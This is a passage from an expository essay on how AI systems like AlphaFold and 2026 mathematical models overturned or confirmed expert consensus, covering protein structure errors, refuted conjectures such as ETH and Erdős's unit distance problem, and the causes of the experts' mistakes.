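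Two years later, at CASP14, the redesigned AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4. Other groups beat it on only four targets. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalled that he had not expected most scores to pass 90 until the late 2020s. The 2018 post doesn't include that estimate, so it depends on his memory. But Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, also write that no one was prepared for the result.

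The predictions were so good that one assessor said the unidentified group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a protein whose structure no one knew. They had failed for almost a decade to solve it from their own X-ray data. X-ray measurements record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases, which are also needed to compute the electron density map. *AlphaFold two years on* explains that a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing phases. AlphaFold2's model was accurate enough for them to solve the structure readily.

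A single surprise doesn't prove the forecasts were unreasonable. AlQuraishi points out that the second-best group in 2020 was about as accurate as expected from the 2018 forecast. The forecast was fairly accurate for the existing groups but not for one newcomer.

There is better evidence that experts shared an error about how to predict structures. When CASP added a category for refining rough predictions in 2008, the organisers assumed that learning from known structures had limits, and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the forces between atoms, or something similar. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this assumption was apparently incorrect. AlQuraishi had also thought that such accuracy might be impossible without simulation. But physics may still help where there are few examples to learn from. In the 2024 contest, the group that best predicted complexes of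 antibodies and their targets combined deep learning with a physics-based method.

### Why the better method took so long

Some of the delay looks like conformity. AlQuraishi writes that the usual procedure, predicting contacts and then feeding them into an elaborate folding program, was so entrenched that most people could not see it as unnecessary. AlQuraishi's alternative, a network that outputs the structure directly, met with resistance, but it also did badly at CASP13, the 2018 prediction contest, so the sceptics had some evidence for their doubts. DeepMind's team also began with conventional folding methods, and found only halfway through the contest that a much simpler procedure was enough.

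The resources needed to search for a better method probably mattered more. DeepMind could try and discard ideas quickly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that the other entrants together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but these were divided among competing groups. Once DeepMind had shown what was possible, others caught up fast. By 2020 several groups had surpassed the 2018 version of AlphaFold, and by 2021 a leading academic group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold2's.

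Lupas and colleagues fear that the protein structure problem may have been too hard for the human mind. That is plausible if it means nobody can work out a large protein's shape in their head. But people designed AlphaFold2, so they were able to find a method. Experts also hadn't claimed to know the shapes that AlphaFold later predicted, so in most cases it filled a gap in their knowledge rather than overturning a consensus.

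One episode from 2020 shows how a consensus can hide the best answer. CASP participants pooled their predictions for ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19 and used many automatic scoring methods to choose among them. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Yet only one scoring method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Some methods rated a model by how closely it resembled the others. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold's models scored poorly because they were so much better than the rest.

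### Errors in published structures

AlphaFold has revealed errors in experts' work, though most are small. The typical one is a register error, in which the researcher traces the path of the chain correctly but puts each amino acid in its neighbour's place. These errors are easy to make in a blurred map, and standard checks often miss them because the chain still has a sensible shape.

Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, searched 16,662 entries with a resolution between 3 and 5 Å. Their method works like this:

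1. AlphaFold2 predicts which amino acids in the protein are close together.
2. A program lists which ones are close together in the published structure.
3. The program slides the two lists along each other. If they match best when at least five consecutive amino acids move to a different place in the sequence, it flags a possible error.
4. It drops the flag if AlphaFold2's confidence is low, if there are too few contacts to judge, or if the two structures have very different shapes in that region.

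The method flagged at least one error in 2,954 entries, or about one in six. The errors involved only 2.3% of all amino acids, and two-thirds of them were shifts by a single place.

A disagreement with AlphaFold2 doesn't prove that the published structure is wrong, so the researchers checked further. For 403 of the flagged errors, there was another structure of the same protein at 2.5 Å or better, usually solved later. In 87% of these cases, the higher-resolution structure did not contain the error. The researchers also moved the chain to the suggested position and compared it with the original experimental map, and the fit improved about 80% of the time. In a bacterial ribosome where 18 amino acids were out of place, the correlation between the model and the map in that region rose from 0.29 to 0.71, and large side chains that had stuck out of the map now lay inside it.

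Another check gave less support. The program checkMySequence, which looks for register errors using only the sequence and the experimental map, found just 90 of the 1,556 flagged errors that were long enough for it to detect. Blurred maps make errors harder to detect, so the program's failure to confirm a flag is weak evidence that the published structure is right. Still, most of the flags lack this independent confirmation, and "one in six" is an estimate of how many entries need a closer look.

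Some flags were certainly false. Two very sharp crystal structures of the *E. coli* protein FimH have different registers in the same region, apparently because neighbouring molecules press on the protein differently in the two crystals. Both structures fit their maps. For a small protein from ticks, two crystal structures and two NMR structures agree with each other and disagree with AlphaFold2. In the human protein calcineurin, one end of the chain can take two real arrangements, and the program flagged the less familiar one as an error.

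Predictions have also corrected experiments within CASP. In 2020 experimenters used a prediction to fix a sequence error in one of the target structures. The correction depended on a single proline, an amino acid, having a form that only about one in 15 prolines take. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes another target for which researchers used AlphaFold2's model to reanalyse the NMR data. The revised structure did better on other measures of quality. But for a very flexible protein in the same contest, the experimenters' structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold2's.

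### The MsbA retractions

The field's most notorious error did not involve AlphaFold. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published a structure of MsbA, a protein that carries fatty molecules across a bacterial membrane. More structures of MsbA and another transport protein followed. In September 2006 a Swiss group published a structure of a related protein that was hard to reconcile with Chang's structure of MsbA.

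Chang found that a homemade data-analysis program had reversed a sign in the data, which turned the map into its mirror image. The error was hard to see at the low resolution of the 2001 data. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006) reports that Chang and colleagues retracted three papers in *Science* and said that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures. Kasper Locher, who co-wrote the Swiss paper, told *The Scientist* that the field might never have seen a retraction of this magnitude (*Retractions unsettle structural bio*).

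Some biochemists already had results that conflicted with Chang's structure. David Clarke of the University of Toronto said his team had trouble getting theirs published. *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, a blog post that draws on Miller's report, adds that reviewers decided major grants partly by whether proposals agreed with the structure.

Reviewers were reasonable to trust a crystal structure over indirect biochemical evidence, since it is normally the better guide. But they also used the structure to decide which contrary evidence other scientists would see. This made the structure look better supported than it was and held back the kind of public evidence that can break a cascade. The later papers may have made things worse, because they looked like further support but depended on the same faulty program.

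Another error involving an inverted map was corrected much sooner. Retraction Watch's *Rapid response authors retract a PNAS paper within six weeks* (2013) describes a paper on a potassium channel whose authors had mistaken the background for the protein. They retracted it within six weeks, after a Nobel laureate spotted the problem. The laureate's standing may have helped, but the mistake was also easier to confirm than the one in MsbA, where Clarke's results suggested that something was wrong without showing what.

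### Where AlphaFold disagrees with experiment

After CASP14, some researchers suggested that AlphaFold2's predictions might be more accurate than the published structures. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), using 102 good crystallographic maps. They calculated the maps without using the published structures, so the maps could not be biased towards them. Any bias would be towards AlphaFold2's predictions, which had served as the starting point for the maps.

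The published structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap arose because some predictions were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong position, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table compares these scores with the distance between the predicted and published positions. Proteins can change shape slightly from one crystal to another, so the last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

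| | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Confidence 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Confidence 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores are useful, but one in ten of the most confident positions was off by more than 2 Å. An error that large can matter a great deal to someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. About 20% of side chains predicted with moderate or high confidence differed substantially from the published structure, and at least 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures of the same protein, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%.

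These results are compatible with the register errors. Terwilliger and colleagues chose good maps, in which an expert can see where the chain goes, whereas Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues looked at blurred ones, where an expert often has to guess. A prediction can also be helpful in one part of a protein and wrong in another. Hryc and Baker (2022) re-examined a cryo-EM structure where this happened in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*. AlphaFold2 shifted one strand by up to four places, which gave it a more plausible pattern of bonds, although the map was too unclear there to show which version was right. Elsewhere in the same protein, its prediction was up to 17 Å from the published model and did not fit the map.

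Some disagreements between prediction and experiment come from how protein molecules pack together in the crystal. In seven CASP14 targets, an assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best predictions differed from experiment, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The predictions may be closer to the protein's shape in a living cell, where those neighbours are absent.

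Newer programs have improved most on the worst predictions. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that scores for single proteins hardly rose between the 2022 and 2024 contests, probably because most were already as high as experimental error allows. Large proteins remained harder. Even the best group scored poorly on three of eight complexes of antibodies and their targets. For RNA, a related molecule with far fewer known structures, deep learning was no better than older methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was available.

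At the 2026 contest in Rome, a Chinese team took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The rankings alone don't show how closely its predictions matched the structures found by experiment.

### Learning from experts without repeating their errors

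AlphaFold2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which probably included many of the structures in which its predictions now reveal errors. It could still learn the right patterns because most of these errors were specific to one structure, and such errors tend to average out in training. For example, one researcher shifted a strand in a ribosome and another shifted a helix in an ion channel, and no simple rule would reproduce both mistakes. Comparison with structures built from better data supports this explanation, because other experts working on the same protein usually did not make the same error.

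For many proteins, AlphaFold2's training data also contained a correct, higher-resolution structure, so it may sometimes be reproducing another expert's result. AlphaFold2 uses related sequences too, which contain evidence about contacts that doesn't depend on how anyone interpreted a map. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues expect this evidence to fit only the correct register, but they did not measure how much each source contributed.

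General-purpose AI agents rely on the same accumulated knowledge. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but that their accuracy fell sharply without them. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

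Errors that most structures share would be much harder to detect this way. One possible source is the software that researchers use to adjust a structure to its map, because some programs push the angles along the chain toward values that are common in known proteins. The structure then passes a standard check on those angles, called a Ramachandran test, even if closer analysis shows an implausible pattern. If nearly every structure in the archive had the same distortion, a network trained on them would learn to reproduce it. AlphaFold2's predictions did slightly better on this test than the published structures that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, with 98% of amino acids in the favoured range compared with 97%, but they fitted the maps much worse.

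Researchers can look for such errors because the archive often keeps the measurements along with the experts' interpretation. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues searched 16,662 entries, and experimental data were available for 12,879 of them. When AlphaFold2 and a published structure disagree, researchers can check which one fits the experimental map.

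## Mathematics: widely believed conjectures that AI refuted in 2026

A checked proof settles a mathematical question for good, whereas a protein structure found by experiment can be wrong. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. In 2026 AI systems settled many famous conjectures, and refuted some that most specialists believed. Nobody had claimed to be certain of them, so the experts' mistake was milder than a wrong verdict in an endgame book. But their beliefs influenced which problems they worked on and whether they looked for a proof or a counterexample.

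### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, a row of points gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős found a better arrangement by shrinking the grid. On a grid with spacing 1, two points $a$ columns and $b$ rows apart are at distance $\sqrt{m}$ if $a^2+b^2=m$. Counting different signs and orders separately, there are 8 choices of $a$ and $b$ for $m=5$, 16 for $m=5\times 13$ and 32 for $m=5\times 13\times 17$. Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number. If we shrink the grid until the distance $\sqrt{m}$ becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has that many neighbours one unit away.

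The grid must be wide enough to contain the distance $\sqrt{m}$, though, so $n$ has to be at least roughly as large as $m$. Each doubling therefore multiplies the number of points by a prime, and the primes keep getting larger. The best choice of $m$ gives about

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always tends to 1. Mathematicians could prove much less. Their best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

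OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The number theorist Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

### A fixed size and a growing number field

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, gives a simplified version of the proof. It starts by treating the point in column $a$ and row $b$ of Erdős's grid as the number $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Among these numbers, called the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, because $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing the first factor by its mirror image gives $(3+4i)/5$, which lies exactly one unit from zero. Every prime that splits like this gives a choice between two mirror-image factors, and these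 choices produce the doublings.

Erdős used more and more primes in the Gaussian integers, while the new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, called number fields. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, and the new fields have degree $2f$, where $f$ grows without limit.

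1. Pick a prime, such as 101, and a field of degree $2f$ in which it splits into $2f$ factors, the most possible. The factors form $f$ mirror-image pairs. Choosing between the two members of each pair, and using powers of them, produces at least $u^f$ elements of length 1, where $u$ is a constant.
2. There are $f$ essentially different ways to place the field's elements on a plane, so each element corresponds to $f$ points. Collect elements with a fixed denominator whose $f$ points all lie within a fixed distance $R$ of the centre.
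3. Link two of the collected elements if their difference is one of the elements of length 1. The fields are of a special kind, in which an element that has length 1 in one placement has length 1 in all of them. Adding such an element therefore moves each of the $f$ points by just one unit, and most of the time the result is still in the collection or close to it.
4. Draw the collection using only one of the $f$ placements. Every link becomes a pair of points one unit apart.

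The drawing has at most $A^f$ points and at least $B^f/2$ pairs, where

$$A=\frac{9R^2}{s^2},\qquad B=\frac{u\pi R^2}{4vs^2}.$$

Here $s$ is a minimum separation between elements and $v$ measures how thinly they are spread. If $u$ is greater than $36v/\pi$, then $B$ is greater than $A$, and the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power $\log B/\log A$, which is more than 1. These constants don't change as $f$ grows, so the power doesn't fall toward 1 as it does for Erdős's grid.

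The difficulty is keeping $u$ and $v$ constant. In larger fields the elements can become too sparse, and factorisation can stop being unique, which leaves fewer usable elements of length 1. But Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to get an infinite sequence of fields that avoids both problems, and number theorists had since used such sequences for other purposes. With the prime 101, Alon and colleagues get a power of about $1+6\times10^{-38}$, which is only slightly above 1 but enough to disprove the conjecture. The AI's proof used several primes, and Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough.

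### Why nobody had found it

The nine mathematicians also commented individually on why people had missed the construction. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that a good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things:

- spend a lot of time on the conjecture in the first place
- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said that it was true
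- believe that it was worth extending Erdős's construction to other number fields
- know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results supply the fields.

The shared belief affected what people tried. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about the problem a little but never about disproving it. One reason was that Erdős's conjecture implies another one, about the number of different distances among $n$ points, which had turned out to be essentially true. That is some evidence for Erdős's conjecture, but a false statement can have true consequences. OpenAI mentions other evidence, from work showing that, in a certain sense, the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

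The long failure to improve on the 1946 grid must also have made the conjecture seem more likely to be true. Bloom suspects this failure encouraged Erdős. But he also thinks most of the effort went into proving the upper bound, and if few people were looking for a better arrangement, their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Fear of dissent is a poor explanation for why mathematicians believed the conjecture. Erdős offered money for a proof or a disproof, $300 in 1982 and $500 by 1995, and anyone who disproved it would have become famous. If conformity played a part, it was because mathematicians trusted a common opinion more than the evidence justified.

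The difficulty of the search seems to have mattered more, because at least one expert did look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, worked on the problem briefly using fields of bounded degree and made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. There are many ways to set up such a construction, and it is hard to keep track of how large everything is.

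Sawin explains why trying larger fields one at a time would not have led to the result. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger field and let the size of the points grow, as Erdős did. This gives the same main term as Erdős's calculation whichever field you choose, because all fields have about equally many small primes once the numbers are large. Someone who tried fields of degree 4, 6 and then 8 would have seen no improvement and had no reason to go on. The gain appears only if the size stays fixed while the degree grows.

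Specialisation made it less likely that anyone would get that far. Three of the commentators with the right background in number theory, Daniel Litt, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had barely heard of the problem, if at all. According to the combinatorialist Noga Alon, probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, but most would not have known the number theory. Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, though, since Tsimerman knew both the problem and the theory.

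Some invented numbers show how these obstacles combine. Suppose a number theorist thinks there is a 10% chance that the conjecture is false, a 10% chance that number fields could be used to refute it if it is false, and a 20% chance of finding the construction in a year if it exists. A year's work then has a 1 in 500 chance of success. If the number theorist had no opinion about the conjecture and put the first figure at 50%, the chance would still be only 1 in 100. The popular belief makes the search less attractive, but success would be unlikely even without it.

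Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if assembled a month earlier and asked to look for one. They had no particular reason to try. Gowers thinks a short series of hints would have brought an expert most of the way to the proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and then, as Sawin suggested, let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. Sawin thought the rest would probably not have been routine even with the last hint. All of them had already seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Still, the experts understood the proof and quickly simplified it, so a hard cognitive limit is unlikely to explain why they missed it.

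Searching with the AI took much less human time. OpenAI had given it a whole collection of Erdős's problems, so nobody had to decide that this one was worth a year of work. Shankar reports that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. It quickly tried ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the right one.

The Jacobian conjecture was refuted in July 2026, for what seems to be a simpler version of the same reason. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. According to Epoch AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions. This map sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge found it with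 Anthropic's model Fable, and that another mathematician thought it mostly showed how many polynomials there are for people to check. The consensus was only partly wrong, because the two-dimensional case is still open, and experts care most about that case, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the next case, unlike in the unit distance problem, a leading expert had spent years trying to disprove a closely related belief.

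A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on $n$ variables that can each be true or false. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets them all. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Researchers found faster methods, including one from 1997 that takes about $2^{2n/3}$ steps, but all of them still had a fixed multiple of $n$ in the exponent.

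In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. A stronger version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, in which each condition can contain up to $k$ variables. It says that as $k$ increases, the best possible exponent gets arbitrarily close to $n$, so trying every setting is almost the best you can do.

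In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of both hypotheses, and Anthropic followed with its own. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed $k$, OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT in about

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where $O$ hides a constant factor. Because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ tends to zero, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$, however small.

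The factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks extremely slowly. For a million variables it is still about 0.7, and the hidden constant can easily cancel the saving. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than any computer could store. Only a proof, not an experiment with such an algorithm, could therefore have shown that ETH was false. In Go or chess, players who reject a good move might notice that it keeps winning.

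### Who believed it

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results assume ETH. Researchers can rely on a hypothesis without believing it, and the best evidence of what they believed concerns SETH. In 2015, most complexity researchers assumed that SETH was true, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought a refutation was entirely possible, but Ryan Williams, then at Stanford, was one of the few experts trying to find one.

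In a talk from around 2014, Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, called this disbelief in SETH "the minority opinion" and joked that there was no chance of being proved wrong in one's own lifetime. Williams had attacked the problem in at least three ways, and each attempt failed but led to something else:

- In 2003 an attempt to turn SAT into a search for triangles in a network led to a faster algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network so that as many links as possible cross between the two parts.
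- In 2010 an attempt using polynomials solved a notorious open problem about the limits of certain circuits.
- In 2013 an attempt using a problem about pairs of vectors led to a faster way of finding the shortest paths between all points in a network.

These failures are evidence against a purely social explanation. Williams openly rejected the majority view, got important results from doing so, and still didn't find a refutation in more than ten years. More dissenters might have found one sooner, but disbelief alone was clearly not enough. Williams disputed only SETH in that talk. ETH is a weaker claim, so it is harder to refute, and probably even fewer people expected it to be refuted.

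The case for the hypotheses looked stronger than it was. If SETH is true, for instance, nobody can substantially speed up the standard way to compute edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Researchers had looked for a faster method for forty years. Finding one would have refuted SETH, so each failure seemed to support it. But edit distance, like many other problems that researchers had linked to SETH, could be just as hard if SETH is false. Fortnow likewise points out that the refutation doesn't show that the consequences of ETH and SETH are false.

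A useful assumption can also come to look true because people use it so much. In *What if they are all wrong?*, Igor Pak (2020) observes that mathematicians argue that a conjecture is true the same way they argue that it is interesting, by checking special cases and showing that it would imply other conjectures. But a long list of consequences, like the very long one ETH had, might instead be a sign that the conjecture claims too much.

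### How wrong the hypothesis was

The refutation has done limited damage because ETH was nearly right. In 1990 Stearns and Hunt proposed a weaker version, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms don't come close to contradicting this, since their exponent, $n$ divided by roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$, is still larger than $n^{0.999}$ for large enough $n$.

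Most of the results that assumed ETH still hold under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly weaker numbers. One example is the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a flat network of $n$ points exactly once. ETH implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that the exponent can't be as small as $n^{0.499}$, or $n$ to any other power below one half. The new algorithm also doesn't help with every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

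In at least one case, however, ETH had led researchers to reject a true conjecture. Cluster Editing is the problem of turning a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most $k$ links. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could do this in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in $k$. Other researchers soon showed that this was impossible if ETH holds, and the question seemed settled. Now that ETH has been refuted, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm. Each step of the earlier argument was correct, but its conclusion depended on ETH, which everyone had believed.

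### What the simpler proofs suggest

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version of the proof. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page refutation that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

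So people could understand the refutation, unlike some perfect lines in chess endgames, but it is harder to say whether they could have found it. Anyone who simplifies a proof knows that the statement is true and that at least one method works, which removes most of the dead ends that Williams faced. Mazor and Pass also had help from ChatGPT, so their paper is weaker evidence of what people can do alone. People most likely missed the refutation because finding it took a great deal of searching, and too few tried because most expected to fail.

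### The exponent of matrix multiplication

An $n$-by-$n$ matrix is a square table of numbers. The method students learn for multiplying two of them takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because a method has to produce all $n^2$ numbers in the answer.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices gives $\omega \leq \log_2 7$, or about 2.81. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), refinements of another of Strassen's methods later lowered the bound to 2.371339 and then, in 2026, to 2.371177. OpenAI's model started from polynomial multiplication instead and lowered the bound to $9/4$, or 2.25.

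The last step of a short proof in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) shows where the number comes from. By the definition of $\omega$, a matrix product that takes $n^3$ multiplications by the school method takes about $n^\omega$ by the best one. So $r$ multiplications can replace at most about $r^{3/\omega}$ of the school method's. Multiplying two polynomials with $p$ coefficients each takes only $2p-1$ multiplications, and the proof shows that one can extract from it the equivalent of at least $p^{4/3}$ school multiplications. Therefore

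$$p^{4/3}\leq(2p-1)^{3/\omega}$$

for every $p$. When $p$ is very large this requires $4/3\leq 3/\omega$, which means $\omega\leq 9/4$.

In November OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication method can improve on the exponent 2.25, so $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and the upper bound of 2.25 had looked like a step in that direction. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote on October 25 about when it is plausible that a known result is the best possible, and five weeks later he published an update in Computational Complexity (2026) in light of the new lower bound.

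The belief that $\omega=2$ may have rested partly on the trend, since the known exponent had kept falling and nobody had found a reason for it to stop above 2. Researchers could draw that conclusion without deferring to one another. The record of attempts is a clearer sign of a shared habit. Researchers spent decades refining one approach for smaller and smaller gains, and the last of these lowered the exponent by less than 0.0002, while the switch to polynomials lowered it by 0.12.

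Williams told Quanta Magazine that people underestimate the power of algorithms and overestimate their own ability to find them. This fits the mistake about ETH, where experts doubted that a faster algorithm existed. Those who expected $\omega=2$ made the opposite mistake and believed in an algorithm that doesn't exist. Being more optimistic or more pessimistic about algorithms in general would have corrected one of these mistakes and made the other worse.

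### How often the majority was right

Reversals get more attention than confirmations, so these cases can't show how often mathematicians are wrong. In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Fortnow made this objection to people who cited past surprises as a reason to doubt that P and NP are different, the central conjecture of complexity theory. He compared their reasoning to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. Most theorems in the field had gone the way people expected, and there had been no large surprise since the early 1990s. The refutation of ETH has since been one, but P versus NP remains open.

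Many believed conjectures also turned out to be true in 2026. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists two more confirmations in theoretical computer science. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, on which opinion had been more divided, and the other is the expected result that algorithms with very little memory don't need randomness. The Hadamard conjecture, which predicts that certain tables of plus and minus ones exist in every size divisible by four, gained further evidence in August, when an AI helped find a table of the smallest size for which none was known.

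The nearest thing to a count comes from OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and obtained results on 372.

| | Number | Share of results | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | | 100% |
| Problems with results | 372 | 100% | 9% |
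| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2% |

On 79% of the problems with results, the result was not a counterexample. That figure doesn't measure how often the majority was right, because some counterexamples overturned no majority view and some other results did. Mathematicians already knew, for example, that Borsuk's conjecture about cutting shapes into smaller pieces fails in high dimensions, so the counterexample in dimension 9 refined an old refutation. Conversely, an algorithm refuted ETH, and a general proof refuted the belief that $\omega=2$. Some of the problems probably had no majority view.

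The 79% may also be too low as an estimate for open conjectures in general, because false ones are sometimes easier to settle. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Gowers at first thought that the AI had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead, because a machine might find one by chance, without deep insight. If AI systems find counterexamples more easily than proofs, false conjectures will be overrepresented among those they have settled so far. The 91% of problems without results could contain a much larger share of true statements, though nobody can tell yet.

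Mathematicians' beliefs about old open problems should also be wrong more often than their beliefs in general, because a conjecture leaves the list of open problems once someone proves it. A false conjecture that everyone tries to prove can stay on the list for eighty years, as Erdős's did.

Smaller collections give roughly similar proportions. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the most prominent problems in the release, and six of the results are labelled "counterexample", "fails" or similar. One is a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, which would have generalised the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), researchers accepted ten of OpenAI's solutions to problems in their collection, including counterexamples to three conjectures. But ten results are too few for a reliable rate, and neither collection records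 what most experts had expected.

AI mistakes also affect these counts. The combinatorics researchers received 21 proposed solutions and rejected 11 because they did not genuinely solve the problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from its large release and repaired 14 others by October 10. AI systems also misjudge which problems they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 geometry conjectures for which it rated its chance of success at 50% or higher. After its attempts, 75 were still open, and eight of the other 25 had been solved before it started.

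A better estimate would need a list of problems fixed in advance, with results reported for every one, as Epoch AI recommends for measuring what AI systems can do. Researchers would also have to ask experts beforehand what answer they expect to each problem and how confident they are. Nobody seems to have done this for the problems that AI settled in 2026. Researchers could still do it for open problems, but they would have to ask before the problems are solved, because people who know the answer tend to misremember what they expected.

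## Conformity, search cost or cognitive limit: what the cases show together

The table shows the evidence from the main cases on the four tests for telling conformity, search cost and cognitive limits apart. A dash means there is no evidence, and "n/a" means there was no error to explain. The last row treats KataGo as the expert.

| Judgment | Reference | Consensus? | Wrong? | Isolation | More skill or time | A hint | Use elsewhere |
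|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: an early 3-3 invasion is bad | AlphaGo's games against itself | Yes | Partly | — | — | Enough | Yes |
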